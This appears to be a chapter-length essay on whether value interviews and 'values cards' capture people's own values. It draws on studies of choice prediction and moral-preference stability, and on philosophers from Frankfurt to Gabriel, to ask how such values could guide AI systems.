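Participants also played five economic games for real money, including one that involved deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys didn't help predict their choices in these games. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with only demographic details such as age and gender, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again.

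The two-hour interview improved predictions of what people say much more than predictions of what they do with money. A values card that does well on further hypothetical questions may therefore still predict real choices poorly. Interviews might still reveal what motivates people, since this one wasn't about sharing or trust. The models also overestimated how much people would maximise their earnings, and a model with that bias could predict someone's choices badly even when given a good account of their generosity.

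### Patients who choose against their stated values

For decades, medical researchers have studied whether patients' choices match their values. In values clarification, patients do an exercise to work out what matters to them before they decide on a test or treatment. A choice is called congruent if it fits the values the patient stated. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 43 randomised trials of such exercises.

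An invented case shows one way to measure congruence. A patient must choose between two operations. She gives survival 40 of 100 importance points and avoiding lasting side effects the other 60. On scales where 100 is best, operation A scores 80 for survival and 30 for side effects, and operation B scores 60 and 70. A totals 50 and B totals 66 when weighted by her points, so B is the congruent choice. If she picks A, researchers using this measure would count her choice as incongruent. But she may want A because she would recover in time for her daughter's wedding, which she wasn't asked to rate.

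Only 11 of the trials reported how many people made choices that matched their values. Witteman and colleagues pooled these trials and found that the exercises reduced mismatched choices by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). The effect is small, and much of the evidence came from people making hypothetical decisions. The best results came from exercises that use a calculation like the one above to show patients which option fits their ratings. The reviewers suggest that this may be partly because these exercises resemble the measure. Open discussion, the method most like a value interview, did not produce strong results.

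These trials also try to bring choices into line with what patients say, so a match afterwards isn't independent evidence that patients described their values accurately. Someone who gave survival too many points could see the calculation, follow it and count as a success. Later regret would be a partial check, and the reviewers recommend measuring it after a long delay. In one trial, the exercise reduced regret only after a year.

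Feeling clear about one's values does not guarantee that one's choices match them. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that an exercise improved congruence, the match between values and choices, without making people feel clearer about their values or less conflicted about the decision. An interviewer who asks whether a card feels right could likewise miss a difference in how well it fits someone's choices.

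### What an 80% prediction rate means

No prediction can be perfect if people answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each person took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the same six pairs of patients appeared in every session.

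In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 people, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time for pairs of patients on which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for three pairs that divided people. Only five people gave the same answer every time for all six pairs. Rushing doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They were less consistent when, by their own priorities, the two patients were nearly equal.

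Suppose a person repeats their own answer to a yes-or-no question 85% of the time, and a model predicts their answers correctly 80% of the time. One might divide 80 by 85 and conclude that the model is 94% as good as it could be. But a model can aim for the person's usual answer, which is easier to match than any single earlier answer. If the person gives their usual answer with probability s, two separate answers match when both are usual or both are unusual:

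r = s² + (1 − s)²

When r is 0.85, s is about 0.92, so a perfect model would be right 92% of the time. If the model has identified the usual answer to a share q of the questions, its prediction rate is

qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

For this to equal 0.80, q must be about 0.86, assuming the person is equally steady on every question. Repeated answers would also agree 85% of the time if the person never wavered on 70% of the questions and in effect tossed a coin on the rest. "85%" can also mean that the person gives their usual answer 85% of the time, which is how Boerstler and colleagues measure stability. In that case, two of the person's answers to the same question would match only about 75% of the time.

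| What "85%" means | Best possible prediction rate | Usual answers that a model scoring 80% has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers match 85% of the time, with equal steadiness on all questions | 92% | 86% |
| Repeated answers match 85% of the time, with 30% of questions a coin toss | 85% | 93% of those that have a usual answer |
| The person gives their usual answer 85% of the time on every question | 85% | 93% |

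In each case, a score of 80% is closer to the upper limit than it looks, but it could still be unimpressive if guessing the most common answer would have scored 75%. The survey results from Park and colleagues can be compared with both limits. Guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and people matched their own answers from two weeks earlier 79.5% of the time. Predictions based on the interviews were right 69.4% of the time, halfway between the two.

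Reports that compare accuracy only with the upper limit can mislead. An earlier version of the same study reported 85% for the interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this meant 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, not 85% of answers correct. In the current version, guessing the most common answer would score 75% on that scale.

Some changes of answer also reflect a change of mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with 404 people, who on average changed 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others changed in no clear pattern. The researchers argue that AI systems should follow changes that come from further reflection and ignore those due to tiredness, but a record of choices isn't enough to tell the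 two apart. An interviewer can ask people why their answers changed, although they may not know.

Close cases are the most useful for finding out how someone weighs one consideration against another, but people also waver most on them. The night-shift case separated Maya's value from Tom's, but if she found it hard, her answer on one day would be weak evidence of her usual view. An investigator would need to use several such cases, or repeat the same case on several days.

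### Someone else's card

A model may predict a person's choices correctly without capturing much that is specific to that person. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models from different sessions of the same person agreed 80% of the time, while models trained on different people agreed 73% of the time. A stranger's choices would therefore have predicted a person's choices nearly as well as that person's own choices from another day.

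Decoys can therefore help test predictions as well as acceptances. An investigator would predict Maya's choices from her own card and again from Priya's. If the predictions from Priya's card were almost as accurate, their accuracy would come from what the two women have in common, or from the investigator's choice of cases that most people decide alike.

None of these studies compared restatements that people accepted with ones they rejected, so they don't show whether acceptance helps predict a person's choices. An investigator could test this by recording 300 people's choices in cases where different wordings of their value lead to different answers, then interviewing them and showing each person several of those wordings in random order. If accepted wordings matched 76% of the choices and rejected ones 58%, acceptance would be informative about motivation. If the figures were 70% and 69%,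 it would not be, though it might still show what people meant.

People should make the choices before they approve a card, because someone who has just approved one may try to act consistently with it. An interview can also change what people value, so a second set of choices some weeks later would show whether the card fits their later choices better than their earlier ones.

### Misses and habits

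People don't always live by the values they hold. One player in the scam game, G05, knew that sharing an email address was risky but gave in when the others insisted, and said afterwards, "I shouldn't have done it." A prediction that G05 would act on a concern for privacy would have been wrong, but the regret suggests that G05 does care about privacy.

A single miss should therefore change an investigator's mind only slightly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who hold a value act on it 60% of the time, and that people who don't hold it do the same thing 40% of the time for other reasons. An investigator who thought it 60% likely that someone held the value should lower that to 50% after one miss. After ten misses in a row, the probability would be under 3% if the choices were independent. People can often fail to act on a value they hold, but it is hard to defend calling the value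 a motive if it never affects what they do.

Correct predictions can mislead too. Another player, G03, didn't want to use social media to look for other victims of the scam. Someone who thought G03 valued privacy would have predicted this, but G03's stated reason was being unfamiliar and uncomfortable with social media. More choices of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, because discomfort with social media and concern for privacy would both lead G03 to avoid it.

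Changing the circumstances can help show whether a choice comes from a value or from habit. Suppose Maya visits a great-aunt with dementia every Sunday, as her card predicts, but the aunt lives next door to Maya's parents, where Maya has Sunday lunch anyway. If the aunt moves to a home across the city and Maya takes two buses to see her, habit is no longer a good explanation. If Maya stops going, the visits may have been part of Sunday lunch, or she may hold the value but find two buses too much after a week at work. An investigator could offer her a lift to see whether the journey was what stopped her.

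## Whether endorsement makes a value one's own

Maya may take two buses across the city every Sunday and still resent the motive that makes her go. Perhaps her mother drilled guilt into her, and she would be glad to lose it. The visits would show that the motive is strong, but not whether she endorses it. That matters for the authority claim, because other people have much less reason to act on a motive Maya wishes she didn't have.

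Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a motive someone's own. Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) reprinted three essays that shaped the argument, by Harry Frankfurt, Charles Taylor and Watson himself. They were writing about freedom and responsibility, but each had to explain when a motive counts as a person's own.

### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand it, without wanting to take any. Usually, though, people also want a particular desire to be the one that leads them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

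Harry Frankfurt imagines three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the second desire to win, though it never does. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires but doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to bring the craving back if it faded.

All three take the drug, so we couldn't tell them apart from a record of their choices. Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict identifies with his wish to abstain, which makes it more his own than the craving. The willing addict has made the craving his own, and may be morally responsible for taking the drug even though he could not have resisted. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the pair is useful because neither man controls what he does, so any difference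 in responsibility has to come from how far the action expresses who he is.

On this view, Maya's "yes" could do more than report a value. If she hears the restated value and wants it to be what moves her, her wanting this is part of what makes the value hers. That would explain how a value can be someone's own even if they mostly fail to live by it. But Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. An offhand "yes" could therefore count as identification without being reflective.

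### Why a higher-order desire should speak for the person

A second-order volition is itself just a desire. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objects that adding such volitions to an inner conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to prevail, but he may also be sick of reproaching himself and wish he minded less. A third-order desire could favour one of these attitudes over the other, but we could then ask why that desire represents him, and the same question would arise at every higher order.

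Frankfurt anticipated this regress. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire, leaving no further question to ask. Watson replied that this only announces an arbitrary refusal to go any higher.

Watson's own solution is to separate valuing from desiring. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any good in the act, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life.

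Values defined in this way don't need a higher-order desire to back them. People can step back from one of their values only by relying on their other values, and if they stepped back from all of them, they would have no standpoint left to judge from. Watson also thinks that people usually ask which course of action is worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires they want to act on. Value interviews fit his picture better than Frankfurt's in this respect, since Maya was asked about the father and the care home, not her own desires.

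On Watson's account, some opinions an interviewer hears may only sound like values. Someone may have learned to think "divorce is wicked" and feel guilty at the thought of leaving, yet see no justification for staying married. Watson calls such attitudes acculturated and doesn't count them as values. Maya's "You don't put your parents away" might have been one of them. An interviewer can't settle this just by asking for her reasons. Maio and Olson found that people have few reasons ready even for values they take very seriously, so Maya could fail to think of a justification without having considered the question and concluded that there isn't one.

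Desires can also temporarily affect people's judgements. If someone accepts a card about self-reliance an hour after a row with a brother who borrows money, they may be accepting it because they are angry. Watson's appeal to what people judge in a "cool moment" is a reason to ask again on another day.

In a 1987 article, Watson conceded that his account had been too rationalistic, because people can wholeheartedly do things they don't think best. A father of three might believe he ought to sell his motorbike, yet ride it every weekend and feel no conflict while riding. A card about avoiding needless risks when others depend on you would describe his considered judgement but leave out his enthusiasm for riding, which is at least as much his own.

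### Checking a sum

Frankfurt returned to the regress in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). He imagines someone who adds up a column of figures and then checks the answer. They could keep checking forever, but they may stop because they are confident that every further check would give the same result, or because more checking isn't worth the trouble. Stopping for either reason isn't arbitrary. Similarly, he says a commitment is decisive when the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change their mind.

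In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters accepts that this stops the regress but argues that it doesn't establish what makes someone a person. The comparison with arithmetic answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it is weaker as an account of authority, because a sum has a correct total whatever the person adding it up believes. If the addict checks his commitment only against his other desires, Watson's question arises again, but if he checks it against what is worth wanting, he is relying on something like Watson's values. People can also easily be confident if they have never looked for a reason to doubt.

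In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt tried to explain identification without appealing to a decision. A person identifies with a desire if they are satisfied with it, meaning only that they have no active wish to change how things stand. Since satisfaction is the absence of a wish and not another attitude, there is nothing further to endorse. But a sedated or exhausted person may also have no wish to change anything, so Frankfurt reintroduced evaluation by requiring that the satisfaction come from the person's understanding and evaluation of their own condition.

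Interviewers who revise a wording until the person agrees face the same question of when to stop. Maya's "yes" is like a carefully checked sum only if she has tested the wording against cases that might have changed her mind, rather than stopping because she liked how it sounded.

It is also unclear what a wholehearted "yes, that's me" expresses. Holton (2009), in *Identification*, reads Frankfurt's 1987 essay as being about acceptance, and notes that one can identify with a desire without endorsing it. A jealous man may stop pretending that his jealousy comes from somewhere else and accept it as part of himself, yet still think badly of it. Frankfurt must have cared about more than this kind of self-acceptance, since Frankfurt (2005) says that when we take ourselves seriously, we are "not prepared to accept ourselves just as we come". An interviewer could ask separately whether a description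 fits and whether the person is glad that it does.

### Putting a value into words

Frankfurt and Watson mostly write as if the desire or value already exists and the question is whether it belongs to the person. Taylor questioned this assumption in *Responsibility for Self* (1976). According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, that is the only text he devoted entirely to strong evaluation. The values-card researchers took their definition of a value from Taylor's work.

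In weak evaluation, a person weighs up what they happen to want, as when someone puts off lunch for a swim so that they can have both. In strong evaluation, they judge the wants themselves as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. They refuse to do a cowardly thing because it is cowardly, not because it would get in the way of something they want more. Giving in to such impulses is incompatible with being the kind of person they aspire to be.

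Taylor denies that people create these evaluations by choosing them. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the French Resistance. Sartre thought that only a choice without grounds could settle it. Taylor answers that if choice had created the two claims on him, the young man could end his agony by declaring one of them void. The dilemma is terrible because he can't do that. If Taylor is right, people endorse a value in response to something that already matters, and saying "I endorse this" isn't enough to make it matter.

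But what matters to a person may not yet have a definite form. Taylor contrasts calling a table brown, which doesn't change the table, with articulation, his term for trying to put into words a still-confused sense of what is important. For example, a man might at first see his struggle with an appetite for cream cake as one between dignity and degradation. Then someone persuades him that it is really about cholesterol and being able to climb the stairs. He still wants to stop eating cake, but his shame has disappeared or turned into something else, and his wish for self-control has become a different motive.

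The new description might free the man from an irrational fear, or it might help him avoid a question about how he wants to live. Taylor doesn't say which, but he insists that the man can get it wrong. He writes that an articulation "can be wrong, and yet it shapes what it is wrong about".

If Taylor is right, Maya's "yes" may not confirm that the interviewer correctly guessed a value she had already formed. She may have had only a memory of her grandmother, an opinion about care homes and a feeling that the two were connected. Several wordings might express these faithfully, such as "someone who knows them should stay close" or perhaps "nobody should be lonely in a full house". Two good interviewers could therefore write different cards without either making a mistake.

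"Keeping a family under one roof" would still be the wrong wording, as Maya saw at once. A wording can also be wrong because it relies on something false or hides a motive the person would rather not see. Maya might accept a wording with either fault, so Taylor gives her acceptance less authority than Wittgenstein's remark about acknowledgement seems to.

Taylor says there is no fixed yardstick for the deepest evaluations, and recommends looking again while being ready to revise any of the words. In *Sources of the Self* (1989) he adds that people can still compare two views by asking what they gain or lose in moving from one to the other. The move is an improvement if it clears up a confusion or takes account of something the earlier view left out. Maya can explain that the new wording accounts for the full house and the old one didn't. Somebody who had only found a more flattering phrase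 would have trouble saying what the old one had missed.

The calculation of how much an acceptance shows also assumed that a restatement is right or wrong before the person responds. In the worse of the two hypothetical interviews, people accepted 570 right restatements and 320 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted wordings already described them. Suppose a quarter of those who accepted a wrong one, 80 people, start to live by it. Then 650 of the 890 accepted wordings, or 73%, describe the people who accepted them. An investigator who followed up a year later and found that 73% of the wordings fitted would be right about people's values at that time, but would overestimate how often the interviews had identified values people already held.

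### The Mafioso

Korsgaard starts from the position of people deciding whether an impulse gives them a reason to act. What they can endorse on reflection depends on what she calls practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being somebody's mother or a doctor. If a mother could no longer think of herself as a mother after abandoning her child, she has an obligation not to abandon the child.

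The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the best-known objection in one of the replies published with Korsgaard's lectures in 1996. Cohen describes an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and doesn't believe in relieving suffering just because it is suffering. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to back out, he steels himself, because otherwise he would no longer be the man he takes himself to be. His values are consistent, he has reflected on them, and he endorses them.

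Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso is, in a real sense, obliged to follow his code. But she thinks he would give it up if he kept reflecting. In her view, the code matters to him only because he is a human being who needs some identity in order to act, and valuing anything commits him to valuing humanity, in other people as well as himself. Many critics doubt the last step, because a man might value his own humanity and remain unmoved by anyone else's. If he can do that without contradicting himself, reflection alone won't make him kind.

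Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to endorse or reject anything, when it could simply watch, and how it determines what counts as a reason. He also objects to explaining moral motives by identity. If someone dies rather than betray others to killers, it misses the point to say that they couldn't have lived with themselves, because the reason they couldn't is what would have happened to the others. An interviewer could make a similar mistake by restating Maya's concern for old people as "You want to be the kind of person who stays close." That would turn it into a concern about her own character, and she might accept the restatement because it is also true.

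The Mafioso shows that a person can fully own a value without being entitled to have others act on it. An interviewer eliciting his values could write him an excellent card, and he could correct it carefully. The value would be his in every sense that Frankfurt, Watson or Taylor had in mind, but a developer would still have no reason to train a chatbot on it.

### Endorsement that somebody else arranged

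In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions children to love the rank and work it has chosen for them. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the adults they become might have second-order volitions that work exactly as Frankfurt requires, because they want to be moved by contentment and are. Watson adds that the same problem affects his own essay, since conditioning could produce a person's judgements about the good life as well as their desires.

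Frankfurt was prepared to accept such cases. He imagines that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and says that the two may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. Even if Frankfurt is right about responsibility, it doesn't follow that the person who caused the addiction can treat the addict's enthusiasm as permission to keep supplying him. How an endorsement came about is much harder to ignore when someone wants to use it as permission than when the question is who is to blame.

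John Christman made this history part of his account. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he put more weight on what they would feel now. Roughly, the value is theirs if they wouldn't feel alienated from it and reject it on learning how they came to have it. Both versions require that nothing distort the reflection, so a drugged or terrified person's approval doesn't count.

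Everyone has to absorb some values without choosing them, and the condition lets people keep these values. A woman who learns that she is generous because her grandfather praised her for sharing sweets will probably be happy to stay generous.

But conditioning can also make people approve of having been conditioned. One of Huxley's citizens might read the state's entire training manual and feel grateful. Christman can reply that her gratitude doesn't count because the manual's methods distorted her ability to reflect, but then he needs to explain which influences distort reflection. All parents shape their children's idea of a good reason before the children can judge it. If that counts as distortion, nobody's values are their own. If only some influences count, the person can't decide which ones, because her own judgement is in doubt. Somebody else has to say what she should have been able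 to question, so the test no longer rests on her endorsement alone.

### An interview about unpaid overtime

Suppose an interviewer asks Denise how a chatbot should answer a man whose boss keeps asking him to work late without pay. "He should stay," she says. "You don't walk out on people." Denise drives a van for a company that delivers oxygen to patients at home, and she often finishes two hours late. The interviewer suggests, "When people are counting on you, your own time comes second." Denise agrees at once. She is proud to be like that and says she would think less of herself if she weren't.

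The value is hers by Frankfurt's standard, and probably by Watson's too, since she would say the same thing when calm. When the interviewer asks where she learned it, Denise says the drivers stand in a circle every morning, and anyone who finished on time the day before has to name a patient they might have let down. A former manager has since published the memo that introduced the circle. The circle's stated purpose was to get the drivers to work more hours without pay.

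To apply Christman's condition, the interviewer shows Denise the memo. She could respond in at least three ways:

- She feels cheated and says she has been a fool. By Christman's condition, the value as worded isn't hers, however sincerely she accepted it ten minutes earlier. If the interviewer asked again after a week, though, she might find that she had been angry at the company and still cared about the patients.

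- She says the company used something she already cared about. Years before the circle began, another driver skipped an old man on her route, and she found him with almost no oxygen left. She would stay late for him whatever the memo said, but not for a boss who is short of staff. The interviewer might now write, "Don't leave someone without what they can't do without."

- She says the memo doesn't matter and that the circle made her a better person. This might be true, or it might be what the circle taught her to say. Christman's condition gives no clear answer unless the interviewer can tell whether the circle left her able to think about leaving on time without shame.

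The second response is the most useful. Denise has a reason for the value that doesn't come from the company, and it leads to a different wording. Under the first wording, the man with the demanding boss should stay, but under the new one he should go home unless someone would be in danger without him. Asking about the history served some of the purpose that Taylor assigns to looking again.

Most interviewers won't have a memo. They can ask who first taught someone a value, whether that person gained anything from it, and what happened to people who didn't share it, but the answers still come from the person whose judgement is in question. The interview is also now part of the value's history. Denise might or might not still want the phrase "your own time comes second" if she learned that it came from a chatbot's summary and not from her. This is worth asking because people in experiments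 have kept opinions they had never given.

### From "this is my value" to "act on it"

Suppose Denise keeps the second wording and it passes every test. Her company could put her card into its scheduling software, which would then assign her every late delivery where a patient might run out, because she never refuses them. The software would be using a value that is truly hers in a way that she never agreed to and that leaves her worse off.

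A chatbot that advises strangers raises a further problem, because they may not share her value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into AI systems. People disagree about morality, so even a developer who had the right theory would be imposing it on those who don't believe it.

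Gabriel considers three ways to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. The second, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or another method of social choice.

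In an interview, Denise accepts a card because it describes her, but she would accept a principle because she could live under it with people who are nothing like her. One such principle for the overtime question might be, "Tell people what they are entitled to refuse, and let them decide how much they owe to those who rely on them." Denise could accept this because it leaves her free to stay late, and a union organiser could accept it because it tells workers their rights. Neither would put it on a card, since it isn't what motivates them.

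This approach may produce principles so general that everybody accepts the words but disagrees about every hard case. Slogans have the same problem, and values cards were supposed to avoid it. The three methods can also give different answers. A majority might vote for a chatbot that discourages a small religion's customs, although nobody would choose that rule if they didn't know whether they belonged to the religion. If the principles are ones that people *could* endorse, someone has to judge which ones qualify. If developers make that judgement, they regain much of the power that the approach was meant to take from them.

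The Moral Graph Elicitation result closest to Gabriel's kind of endorsement is that 89% of participants agreed their own value had ended up in a fair position. They were judging an arrangement that included other people's values, rather than whether a card fitted them. But the voters had compared values by whether a person in a story had become wiser, and nobody had asked them to propose terms that people of different faiths could share.

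The chatbot told the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card that her card wouldn't guide its conversations with everyone. It could also have told her that Muslims and Buddhists would use the same system, and asked what rule she and they might both accept. She might have settled for a chatbot that answers questions about each religion accurately and doesn't encourage anyone to follow one. Or she might have refused any terms, because she believed it was wrong to help anyone towards a false God. A defender of Gabriel's approach would then have to decide whether her refusal counts against the principle, or whether people who won't accept any shared terms lose their say over what the terms are.
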